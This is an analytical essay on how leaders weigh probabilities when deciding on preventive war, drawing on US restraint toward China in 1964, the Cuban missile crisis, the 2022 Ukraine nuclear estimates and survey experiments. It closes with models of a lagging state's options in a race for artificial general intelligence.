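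On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test its bomb than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open attacking China's nuclear sites if war broke out for other reasons, and acting jointly with the Soviet Union. Johnson approved this the same day. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States. China carried out the test on 16 October.

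### A certain test and an uncertain loss

By September 1964 American leaders had little doubt that China would get the bomb, but they were much less sure what they would lose by it. The State Department's study separated the test from its consequences, whereas Japan's leaders had treated two dangers, one nearly certain and one doubtful, as a single decline. In November 1963 Robert Komer, an official on Bundy's staff, wrote to Bundy that if the Chinese were going to remain "basically cautious", there would be "less incentive for us" to attack.

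Probability weighting can also discourage war when the certain loss is small. Suppose the Chinese bomb was a loss of 20 for the United States, on the scale of the earlier example, where decline was a loss of 80 and defeat a loss of 100. Leaders who weighed the odds accurately would attack if they put the chance of defeat below about 24%. Leaders with the estimated decision weights would attack only if they put it below about 18%, because the formula exaggerates chances of that size. The weights make war less attractive when the certain loss is below roughly a third of the loss from defeat, and more attractive when it is above that.

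The prospect of gaining only four or five years may also have discouraged officials from risking a war. People tend to undervalue partial protection, as in the insurance experiment, but the officials' refusal can be explained without that tendency.

Not everyone accepted the reassuring estimate. Bundy thought a summary of it "defused the issue too much". George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China. In general, the officials who expected the most harm from the bomb were the most interested in an attack. This pattern would fit if the size of the loss governed their choice, but some may have decided about the attack first and then judged the threat to match.

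### Weighing the reasons for restraint

The best-supported explanation for American restraint is doubt that a strike would work, because this doubt appears at every stage. Truman had too few bombs, the drafters of NSC 68 did not expect atomic attacks to defeat the Soviet Union, and Robert Johnson did not expect to find every Chinese site. Doubt cannot be the whole explanation, since a government that found the danger intolerable would have worked harder to make a strike possible.

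The belief that decline was avoidable or bearable explains much of the rest, particularly in 1950 and 1964. It explains Eisenhower's restraint in 1953 least well, because he thought for a time that the arms race could end only in war or dictatorship. The horror of nuclear war seems to have kept him from starting one.

There is little evidence that American leaders overweighted a small chance of disaster. In 1954 officials expected Soviet retaliation, so they did not think the chance was small. Overweighting is more plausible in the case of China. Robert Johnson wrote that retaliation "could not be ruled out" if American bombers struck China's nuclear sites during a limited war, a phrase people use for a chance they think is low but want others to take seriously. But nobody recorded a probability, and Chinese troops had fought the Americans in Korea little more than ten years earlier, so fear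 of war with China could have been proportionate to the risk. President Johnson also had an electoral reason for restraint, since he was running as the peace candidate in November 1964.

It is harder to say how much the moral objection mattered. Truman and Ridgway stated it plainly, and NSC 68 gave it decisive weight. Kennedy, however, thought aloud about sending an anonymous aircraft to bomb the Chinese sites, and Eisenhower could present preventive war as a duty to future generations. Silverstone's 2003 paper describes American reluctance as real but neither dominant nor stable. His later book, *Preventive War and American Democracy* (Silverstone, 2007), puts more emphasis on a belief, shared for several decades, that it was wrong to start a war without an imminent threat. Such a belief may have worked mainly by making an attack more damaging politically. Robert Johnson's second study treats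 foreign and domestic outrage as a drawback to weigh against the benefits.

### The wars that did not happen

People who study preventive war often start from a list of wars. Silverstone quotes the political scientist Randall Schweller's claim that every preventive war by a great power, from Sparta's to Nazi Germany's, was started by a non-democracy. Even if this is true, it does not show how often non-democracies foresaw decline and kept the peace.

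Studying only the wars that happened can make the certainty effect look stronger than it is. Imagine 100 governments that foresee a loss of power. 90 think it certain and 10 think it likely, and one in ten of each group goes to war. A historian who studies only the ten wars will find that leaders thought decline certain in nine of them, and may conclude that this certainty led them to fight. But the governments that thought decline certain were no more likely to go to war than the others. The historian could discover this only by also counting the governments that stayed at peace.

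The surviving records add to the problem. Leaders who start a war have a reason to describe decline as inevitable, because they need to justify the war, while those who decide against one have less to explain and may never have discussed it openly. Gentile notes that American leaders after 1945 were often cryptic when they advocated preventive war, because striking first went against a powerful national ideal. When Burr and Richelson wrote, Robert Johnson's study of attacking the Chinese sites was still classified, except for an edited version of its conclusions.

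The American decisions help to fill this gap, but they don't refute the certainty effect. The officials who decided against war in 1950 and 1964 did not think a large loss was certain, so the effect gave them little reason to fight. Only Eisenhower's case counts against it, and only to the extent that he believed what he wrote to Dulles. A better test would be to collect the forecasts in which leaders treated a heavy loss from decline as certain, and only then check which of their governments went to war.

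## The chance of nuclear war in Cuba in 1962 and Ukraine in 2022

American officials who considered bombing China's nuclear sites never wrote down how likely they thought retaliation was, but officials in two other crises did estimate the risks they faced. President Kennedy later said he had thought there was as much as an even chance that the Soviet Union would go to war over its missiles in Cuba in October 1962. In 2022, American intelligence analysts reportedly saw a 50% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine if its army faced a disastrous defeat. Kennedy and President Biden each had to decide how much to give up to lower the risk of a catastrophe, as a declining state must when it considers war, although neither president was choosing between certain decline and war.

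### Two predictions about deterrence

Leaders who overweight a small chance of nuclear war will be easier to deter. If the 1992 formula for losses holds for chances this small, it gives a 2% risk a weight of about 6%, so a threat that carries this risk would deter them about three times as much as the odds warrant. This helps keep the peace even when a threat is barely believable, but a state might also abandon an ally or give up a province to avoid a risk too small to justify the sacrifice. A rival that noticed would have reason to threaten it again.

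Overweighting restrains whichever state has to take the next dangerous step, so it does not always favour the state that makes the threats. In 2022 it restrained the American government whenever Washington considered sending Ukraine a more powerful weapon. It would also have restrained the Russian government if Moscow had wanted to use a nuclear weapon, since NATO might then have joined the war.

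Leaders who neglect a small chance of nuclear war are not restrained by it, as in the earlier numerical example, where leaders who ignored a 1% chance of ruin chose war. Experiments give some reason to expect that people will overweight a small risk when they read about it and neglect it when they learn about it from experience.

### Kennedy's odds and Bundy's

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites or invade the island. Kennedy instead ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. After thirteen days Khrushchev agreed, in return for a public promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and a secret one that it would withdraw its own missiles from Turkey.

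According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy told him after the crisis that the odds of the Soviets going "all the way to war" had seemed to be between one in three and even. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, notes that Kennedy did not specify nuclear war, though Scouras thinks a conventional war begun by the Soviets would probably have become nuclear. In 1988, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the risk of nuclear war at no more than about one in a hundred.

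Kennedy and Bundy could both have been right only if a war between the superpowers had been very unlikely to turn nuclear. If the chance of war was one in three, a 1% chance of nuclear war would mean that a war had only about a 3% chance of escalating, or 2% if the odds of war were even. Few people in either government can have thought escalation that unlikely, so the two men almost certainly disagreed about the danger. Kennedy spoke soon after the crisis, when he may still have felt its strain, whereas Bundy had known for 26 years that it ended peacefully.

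A third estimate is higher than either. *We Haven't Got But One More Day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) models the crisis as a game of chicken, in which each side hopes the other will give way before they collide, and finds that the probability of nuclear war rose as high as 60% during the thirteen days. The model's inputs come from historians' accounts of the crisis, so different accounts could produce a different estimate.

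Dixit and colleagues argue that both sides lost control over the risk, and Glaeser (2025) finds a reason why neither leader might have noticed. Kennedy and Khrushchev both had trouble controlling their military units once these left their peacetime routines and deployed, yet each believed the other side remained in control. A leader who thinks this way will judge the chance of war mainly by what his opponent wants and will underestimate the danger from accidents and disobedience.

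One such danger came from a Soviet submarine. American ships dropped depth charges to force it to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes conflicting accounts of what happened next. In some, the commander ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In others, Arkhipov calmed the commander down, but the submarine never came close to firing. According to Scouras, neither Kennedy nor Bundy knew of the incident when he gave his estimate, and it is unclear whether knowing would have changed either estimate, since both men could have imagined such an incident.

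### Accepting a large risk

Kennedy did not neglect the danger, if he believed what he told Sorensen, because he thought the chance of war was large.

Kennedy's figure isn't evidence of overweighting either. The formula gives a one-in-three chance a weight of about 35% and an even chance a weight of about 45%, so it exaggerates almost nothing in this range. If Bundy was right, Kennedy misjudged the odds, which is a different error from overweighting them. Overweighting could not make a 1% risk feel like a one-in-three risk, because the formula gives 1% a weight of only about 4%.

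Someone who thinks a risk is large may still accept it if the alternative seems nearly as bad. Snyder (1978), in *Rationality at the Brink*, describes Kennedy as torn between avoiding war and avoiding the loss of prestige and credibility from backing down. Kennedy held that a compromise would lower the immediate risk of war but raise the risk later. Suppose he thought that standing firm carried a 33% chance of war and would settle the matter, while yielding carried a 10% chance of war now and, if that passed, a 30% chance later, perhaps over Berlin. The total risk from yielding would then be 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. A president with those beliefs would stand firm even if he cared only about avoiding war.

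Snyder doubts that leaders reach such beliefs from the evidence alone. He argues that when the facts are ambiguous, leaders tend to suppress a painful conflict between two aims by persuading themselves that one policy serves both. Kennedy may have been right that yielding would bring on a later war. But the belief also spared him from choosing between peace and prestige, which is a reason to treat it with some suspicion.

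Kennedy also worked to reduce the risk he had accepted. He began with a blockade instead of an air strike, did not retaliate when a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, and gave up the missiles in Turkey. A leader who weighed a one-in-three chance of war accurately would have good reason for each of these choices.

### Testing prospect theory on the crisis

Haas (2001), in *Prospect theory and the Cuban missile crisis*, tried to separate ordinary calculation from the risk-taking that prospect theory predicts. He used American and Soviet records to reconstruct the options that Kennedy and Khrushchev saw before each major decision, and the benefits, harms and chances of success they expected from each. He then used the logic of a game tree, which maps each side's possible moves and the other's replies, to work out what a leader who maximised expected utility would have chosen.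 Where Kennedy or Khrushchev chose something riskier, Haas asked whether prospect theory explained the choice better.

Haas reads prospect theory as predicting that leaders will take excessive risks when they believe they are already losing and also see the probabilities attached to their main options as moderate or high. He found that the evidence supported this prediction for the most important decisions of both Kennedy and Khrushchev.

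Any explanation of Khrushchev's decision to send the missiles depends heavily on what he believed. By 1961 the Americans had discovered that they were far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev feared that lead and an invasion of Cuba. Taquechel (2010), in *Validation of Rational Deterrence Theory*, recounts Haas's reasons for thinking that Khrushchev expected the Americans to find the missiles. The shipment was the largest amphibious deployment in Soviet history, American spy planes regularly flew over Cuba, and Khrushchev tried to persuade Kennedy to stop the flights. A 1960 Soviet report, which the leadership took seriously, had also named an attempt to place nuclear missiles in Cuba as one of the two things most likely to provoke an American attack.

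If Khrushchev believed all this, he knowingly took a dangerous gamble. Other scholars whom Taquechel cites think he expected to install the missiles in secret, or doubted that the Americans would do more than protest. In that case he misjudged the odds, and prospect theory has less to explain.

O'Neill's objection about scales also applies to Haas's method. A historian who calls a gamble excessive must decide how much each outcome mattered to the leader. Suppose war over Cuba would have been a loss of 100 for the United States, and accepting the missiles a loss of 20. A one-in-three risk of war then looks excessive, because the expected loss is about 33. If accepting the missiles would have been a loss of 40, the same choice was sensible. Historians can tell from the records that Kennedy thought the missiles mattered a great deal, but not whether 20 or 40 is nearer the truth.

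Haas's result, if it holds, concerns leaders' willingness to gamble when they face losses. It does not show how they treat a very small chance of disaster, because his prediction applies only to moderate and high probabilities. Kennedy's estimate of the chance of war was in that range, but Bundy's was far below it.

### The American estimates of autumn 2022

In September 2022 Ukrainian troops drove the Russian army out of most of the Kharkiv region and put pressure on its forces around Kherson in the south. Russian President Vladimir Putin called up 300,000 reservists and said he would use every available means to defend Russian territory, adding that this was not a bluff. He then announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, including Kherson.

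The journalist Bob Woodward reports in *War* (2024) that American estimates of the chance that Russia would use a tactical nuclear weapon had risen from 5% to 10%. In late September 2022, new intelligence from inside the Russian government raised the figure to 50% if Russia faced a catastrophic defeat, such as the encirclement of some 30,000 troops around Kherson. David Sanger of the New York Times, in *New Cold Wars* (2024), describes a similar CIA warning that the chance might reach 50% or more if Ukrainian forces broke through the Russian lines and seemed about to retake Crimea. Both writers rely heavily on unnamed officials. William Burns, the CIA director at the time, said publicly in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk, but gave no number.

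Both versions of the estimate were conditional, and neither condition was met. Russian commanders withdrew their troops from the city of Kherson in November before Ukraine could trap them, and Ukraine did not come close to retaking Crimea. Russia's non-use of nuclear weapons is therefore very weak evidence about whether 50% was a good estimate.

The condition also affects how large the danger was. If officials had thought there was a one-in-four chance of such a defeat, the risk from it would have been 12.5%, not 50%. The formula gives 12.5% a weight of about 19% and 50% a weight of about 45%. A president who remembered the 50% but forgot the condition would have more than doubled the risk's weight in his decisions, much as people in the pseudocertainty experiments answered as if they had already reached the second stage.

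People may also say 50% when they mean that nobody knows. Scouras noticed that personal estimates of nuclear risks tend to be either 1% or 50%, and concluded that human intuition about these risks is fairly coarse. The estimates for Cuba fit this pattern, with Bundy's at the low end and Kennedy's upper figure at the high end.

### What Washington did and withheld

The American government responded to the autumn alarm mainly by warning Russia. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said publicly that using nuclear weapons would have catastrophic consequences and that officials had spelled these out in private. Biden said at a fundraiser in October that the world had not faced the prospect of "Armageddon" since the Cuban crisis. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, spoke twice to his Russian counterpart that month, and Burns met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara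 in November. American officials also encouraged China and India to speak out against the use of nuclear weapons.

The United States kept arming Ukraine and did not make it stop its offensives, but it had limited its help from the start. Biden refused to send American troops or enforce a no-fly zone, either of which could have meant shooting at Russians. He also withheld ATACMS, a ballistic missile with a range of about 300 kilometres. Ukraine received a shorter-range version in autumn 2023 and the full-range one in 2024, but Biden did not let it fire them into Russia until November 2024. Fear of escalation was one reason for the delay, and the Pentagon also worried about its own small stock.

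If American officials overweighted small chances, they would have been most over-cautious when the estimated risk was low. Under the formula, a fivefold rise in the risk, from 10% to 50%, less than triples its influence on the decision. The limits on American weapons fit this pattern loosely. They were in place before the alarm, changed little during it, and lasted long after Russia had left Kherson. However, the danger that autumn came from a possible Russian collapse, and stricter limits on long-range missiles would have done little to reduce it. The government may have responded with warnings because they were better suited to the problem.

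Critics of Biden say that Russian threats frightened him into giving Ukraine too little aid, and too slowly. His defenders say that he kept Ukraine in the war while avoiding nuclear war. Deciding between them would require knowing how much withholding weapons changed the risk of nuclear use. Withholding a missile might have been justified despite serious harm to Ukraine if it lowered that risk by five percentage points, but was probably too cautious if it lowered the risk by only a thousandth of a point.

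### No agreed probability

Experimenters tell their subjects the correct probability, but nobody can do this for leaders in a crisis, and the outcome does not reveal it. Peace in 1962 is compatible with Bundy's 1%, Kennedy's one in three and the game model's 60%. A weather forecaster can check a 30% chance of rain by counting how many of a hundred days with that forecast were wet, but the Cuban crisis happened only once.

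Because the crises can't be repeated, historians could try to estimate the chance of nuclear war from near misses. Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war and built a model of 14 ways such a war could begin. They declined to calculate a probability because they would have had to judge how close each incident came to nuclear war, and experts disagree about that. Some scholars think many of these incidents came quite close, while others think none since 1945 did.

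Asking experts directly doesn't help much. In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists how likely a nuclear attack was somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100%. The published report emphasised the average, 29%, but Scouras calculated a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points and concluded that there was no consensus. No attack took place in those ten years, an outcome that had about a 71% chance if the average was right.

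The probability also depends on what the person judging it could have known. Kennedy did not know about the nuclear torpedo, so an estimate that was reasonable on his information might look too low to someone who did. A historian can look for overweighting using the leader's own estimate, without knowing the true probability. But to judge whether a government was too frightened or not frightened enough, the historian needs both, and some idea of how much the government valued what it was protecting.

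### How well officials judge the odds

Researchers can at least test officials on questions that have answers. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from NATO countries and their partners. The officials were heavily overconfident. Of the statements they rated 90% likely to be true, fewer than 60% were. A couple of minutes of training improved their results.

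Overconfidence of this kind could lead officials to neglect a nuclear risk even if they weigh probabilities correctly. An adviser who is 90% sure that a threat is a bluff allows a 10% chance that it is real, but if his judgements are as poor as those in Friedman's study, the chance that he is wrong is over 40%. Officials study an actual nuclear threat much more closely than a survey question, so it would be rash to apply that figure to one. The direction of the error is still worrying, because the advisers who are most confident that a threat is a bluff allow the smallest chance of disaster. Overconfidence can also lead an adviser to exaggerate a danger, if he is too sure that an attack is coming.

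Stating the odds as numbers seems to have mixed effects. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman and two colleagues gave national security professionals assessments of risky actions. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support the actions, and more interested in gathering further information, than those who read vaguer phrases. But when the professionals made their own estimates, using numbers increased their overconfidence. Putting a figure such as "50%" in an intelligence report may therefore make a president more careful but also make the report's writers more overconfident.

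McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, explains why leaders may not improve with practice. Weather forecasters become good at predicting rain because they predict often and soon learn whether they were right. Leaders get very little such feedback on nuclear brinkmanship. McDermott expects overconfidence to be worst in rulers who face few institutional limits, since they tend to choose advisers for loyalty and hear few objections. In simulated war games, the more overconfident players were also more likely to attack. If she is right, the restraint that overweighting brings may be weakest in governments where one person decides.

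### American troops and enemy civilians

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment that directly tested attitudes to nuclear weapons, though not attitudes to small chances. In autumn 2024, the researchers asked 2,957 American adults, recruited online, to imagine a ground war with Iran that the United States was going to win. Respondents could continue the war or end it quickly with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. The researchers varied how many American troops would die if the ground war continued. Some respondents considered a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and others considered one that would kill two million.

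Support for the smaller strike was 13.8% when the scenario did not mention American deaths, and 50% when it put them at 40,000. The first figure comes from a group the researchers added about a month after the others, whose scenario emphasised political opposition at home instead. Among the groups that were given a number of American deaths, support was already above 20% when only 100 troops would die. Support for the strike that would kill two million rose less, from 14.8% to 35.9%.

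The researchers also compared support for two strikes that each saved 8,000 American troops, one by cutting deaths from 8,000 to zero and the other by cutting them from 20,000 to 12,000. More people supported the first, as Slovic and colleagues had predicted from the flattening of the value function. On the curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for money, the cut from 8,000 to zero is worth about 23% more than the cut from 20,000 to 12,000. Respondents may also have liked ending American losses completely, a preference similar to that of the students who refused half-protection from insurance.

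None of this tests how people weight probabilities. Respondents were given numbers of expected deaths and had to trade American lives against Iranian ones. The survey did not vary the chance that the strike would fail or lead to a wider nuclear war. To learn whether people overweight or neglect such a danger, researchers would have to hold the deaths constant and tell different groups that the strike carried no risk of nuclear retaliation, a 1% risk or a 5% risk.

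The survey suggests that reluctance to use nuclear weapons depends heavily on the alternatives. When one group of respondents considered only the larger strike, 27.6% supported it. When they could also choose the smaller one, total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40%. Many described the smaller strike as a lesser evil. Officials who draw up options for a president could have the same effect, intentionally or not.

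### Decades without a nuclear war

Slovic and colleagues think that American leaders held back in Korea and Vietnam partly because they remembered Hiroshima and feared escalation, and that this memory and fear have since faded. Their survey did not measure change over time, but Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, uses research on other rare disasters to explain why memory and fear might fade.

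Rendall argues that unless international politics changes, nuclear war will be a predictable surprise, a disaster that catches leaders unprepared although they had all the information they needed to foresee it. He thinks the annual risk is closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million, and even a small annual risk adds up over time. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through the next century without a nuclear war would be about 37%.

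People easily put such a danger aside because they judge risks partly by how readily examples come to mind. Familiarity makes the danger even easier to put aside. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA officials had grown relaxed about small flaws in its design because earlier flights with the same flaws had landed safely. Rendall fears that governments likewise treat decades of nuclear peace as evidence of safety.

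The absence of nuclear war between 1945 and 2022 is much weaker evidence of a low annual risk than it feels. If the annual risk had been 1%, the chance of no nuclear war in those 77 years would have been 46%. At 0.1%, it would have been about 93%. The absence of war therefore makes very high annual risks implausible, but only mildly supports 0.1% over 1%. For the same reason, Rendall says we cannot get the probability from historical frequencies, though he thinks theory and history allow a rough guess.

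Surveys suggest that people do not simply ignore the danger. In 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to 50%. In the 1980s, 44% of students surveyed at the University of New Hampshire thought that a nuclear war before 2000 was at least as likely as not. Most did not expect or want to survive one. Yet only 12% took part in any activity related to the arms race, while more than half were involved in other social and political causes.

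These students had not rounded the chance down to zero. Rendall suggests that people expect nuclear war at some distant date, see no easy way to prevent it, and turn to problems that seem more urgent or easier to solve. They may also be acting in their own interest. If deterrence makes conventional war less likely now, and nuclear war will probably come after they are dead, the present generation gets most of the benefit and later generations suffer most of the harm. A government that accepts this trade-off may be selfish without having misjudged or misweighted any probability.

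Neglect better describes what can happen in a long crisis, when leaders take one risky step after another and nothing goes wrong. The United States gave Ukraine rocket launchers, then tanks, then longer-range missiles, then permission to fire them into Russia, and Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. Officials could reasonably conclude that the danger was smaller than they had feared. But if each step had carried a 2% risk of nuclear use, they would still have had an 82% chance of taking ten steps safely, and the eleventh would have carried the same 2% risk.

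## The options of a state that falls behind in AI

Leaders who fear losing a race for advanced AI know much less about what it could do than Kennedy and Biden knew about nuclear weapons. The winner would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and perhaps soon afterwards a superintelligence far beyond any human. Some writers think the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. If they are right, a lagging state, one that is behind and fears staying behind, faces a decline at least as bad as the one Japan's leaders foresaw in 1941. In December 2026, that description fits China better than the United States, but the arguments would apply to whichever was behind.

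### Six responses

A lagging state has at least six ways to respond, and its leaders could combine several of them.

| Response | What the state gives up for certain | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Accept inferiority | Its claim to equality | Mistreatment by a stronger rival |
| Try to catch up | Money, chips and skilled people | Staying behind anyway |
| Race with fewer safeguards | Time for safety testing | Losing control of its own AI |
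| Bargain | Whatever it concedes | A rival that breaks its word |
| Sabotage the rival's project | Little at first | Failure, discovery and retaliation |
| Use force | Lives and trade | Defeat or nuclear war |

The last five are gambles, although a bargain also includes a sure concession. Accepting inferiority is a sure loss only for leaders convinced that a rival with AGI would dominate them. If they think the rival might suffer setbacks, share the technology or fail to turn its lead into power, it is a gamble too.

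Falling behind in AI may not be a loss. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that the country that comes second still gains something, because it can adopt AGI once its rival has developed it. Second place would then be an improvement compared with today, but a loss for leaders who compare it with equality with the rival or with the lead they had hoped to have.

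A state can also accept second place and prepare for it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. A lagging state that followed this advice would have less to lose by coming second, though it would be no more likely to get AGI first.

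Sabotage may be tempting because a state seems likely to lose less by it than by going to war. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, although both would gain from cooperating. Economic growth is highest if they cooperate, but they end up sabotaging each other. The contest becomes less stable when Root adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes. Adding risks that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control, could make cooperation possible.

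### The beliefs behind a preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, study when a state might go to war over AGI. They published a final version through the research organisation RAND as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes at length. Their framework has four variables:

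- how the balance of power is expected to shift
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including conflict in the form of excessive demands once the rival is stronger

These are close to the conditions Levy set out in 1987. Burdette and Demelash add an account of which beliefs about AGI would satisfy them. An attack is more likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and most likely if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. A leader who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces would think there was time to catch up and have less reason to attack.

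Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The leading state would know from experience what AGI was worth, and it might have better means of attack. But the United States did not go to war to keep its nuclear monopoly.

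In the final version, Burdette and Demelash write that leaders "might roll the iron dice" only if they believed that AGI would shift the balance of power decisively and irrevocably, leaving them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without leading to a general war that might destroy them anyway. Leaders who believed all this would choose war even if they weighed the odds accurately, with no certainty effect, because they would expect destruction from waiting and a tolerable result from fighting.

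Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thinks that officials need to understand how powerful AI may become, but that convincing them could also make an attack more likely. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides a little evidence for this. It describes exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave its first developer an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. But the participants held these beliefs before the exercises, so the exercises cannot show that the beliefs caused the advice.

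### Two nuclear-armed rivals

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that China or the United States would start a war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks could. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and his colleagues find it hard to imagine either fighting the other to stop an activity that looks harmless.

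They nevertheless treat the Cuban missile crisis as a warning. The United States accepted what Kennedy thought was a large risk of war, and leaders might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if they could see that the rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

A state would find it hard to tell how far it had fallen behind in AI. In 1962 the Americans had photographs of the missile sites in Cuba, but AI cannot be counted like missiles, and Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of its capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that there is also no obvious threshold at which to attack an AI project. This uncertainty gives leaders a reason to hold back, but it could also lead them to assume the worst about a secretive rival.

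An AI race could contribute to a war that begins over another dispute. Factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States already disagree about the island's status. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Historians would find it difficult to tell how much AI had contributed to such a war.

### Racing towards a shared disaster

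*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows that states could rush to build AGI with few safeguards even if they don't distort any probabilities. The certainty effect is therefore not needed to explain this gamble, though it might seem to encourage it.

Tan's model has two states, each able to deploy AGI first. The system has a value of V if it behaves as intended, and the probability of this is π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D, whichever of them deployed it. The leader also pays a development cost, I. The follower gets a share, S, of the benefits, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The two expected payoffs are:

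Leading = (1 − S) × πV − (1 − π) × D − I

Following = S × πV − (1 − π) × D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out when the state compares the two. If S is zero, leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose AGI is worth 100, the chance that it behaves as intended is 50%, a catastrophe means a loss of 300, and development costs 10. A leader can expect 50 − 150 − 10 = −110, and a follower −150. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but a state that is sure its rival will go ahead does better by going first. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 3,000 instead, leading would bring −1,460 and following −1,500, so the advantage of leading would still be 40.

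Tan calls the range in which this happens the "suicide region". With the original numbers, a state wants to deploy before its rival if AGI is worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if AGI is worth more than 320. Between those values, each state races to deploy even though it expects a negative payoff. A worse catastrophe raises the upper limit but not the lower one, which widens the region.

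Tan notes that in a nuclear standoff, a state that does not strike first can expect to survive. In the AI model, however, waiting does not protect a state, because its rival's mistake would ruin both sides.

Tan's states are neutral towards risk and weigh every outcome by its exact probability. They can race even when the follower's loss is not certain. For example, if followers could expect a fifth of the benefits, leading would bring −120 and following −140, so both states would still race. Reckless racing is therefore not by itself evidence that leaders give extra weight to certainty, although Tan's description of states preferring a slim chance of survival to the follower's "certain doom" sounds like the certainty effect.

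The result depends heavily on the assumption that the follower gets almost nothing. In the example, a state that could count on 40% of the benefits would no longer gain by going first, which is why Tan suggests sharing them. He also suggests making developers liable for the harm they cause.

The second assumption is that the risk of catastrophe is the same whoever deploys. If the rival, no longer under pressure, spends longer on safety and raises the chance of success from 50% to 70%, the expected loss from following falls to 90, and the lagging state does better to drop out. Many leaders may instead believe that the rival's AGI is more dangerous than their own. If they give it a 40% chance of behaving as intended, their expected loss from following is 180, and they have more reason to race. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium, and it increases with the size of the catastrophe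 they fear.

Abraham and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two countries choose their pace before the race begins. When the perceived risks of AGI exceed the first mover's advantage, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Tan assumes that the rival is already racing and will not stop. A government would have to judge which model fits its situation, and its judgement could change the outcome, because a state that assumes its rival cannot be stopped gives the rival a reason to assume the same.

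### What decision weights would add

Applying the estimated weights to these choices requires inference, but the earlier numerical example can show the direction of the effect. Suppose that a state that accepts inferiority will be subordinated, a certain loss of 80. A crash programme to catch up has a 15% chance of succeeding and avoiding any loss. If it fails, the state is subordinated and has also wasted resources, for a total loss of 100.

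These are the same numbers as in the original choice between decline and war, so leaders with the estimated weights prefer the crash programme, despite its larger expected loss. The certainty effect favours any gamble that offers a way out of a sure loss, whether that gamble is a war or a research programme.

The next table compares the weighted losses from three responses if subordination is certain and if it is about 66% likely. In the second case, a failed crash programme still wastes 20 even if the rival never uses its lead. The loss from war stays the same because defeat is equally damaging whether or not the rival would have become a threat.

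| Response | Subordination certain | Subordination 66% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Accept inferiority | 47.3 | 26.3 |
| Crash programme | 41.3 | 31.4 |
| War, ignoring any nuclear risk | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| War, overweighting a 1% chance of nuclear ruin | 56.3 | 56.3 |

When subordination is certain, leaders who exaggerate the nuclear risk choose the crash programme and reject war, while those who ignore the risk find the crash programme and war equally attractive. When subordination is only likely, both groups accept inferiority, and war is by far the worst choice.

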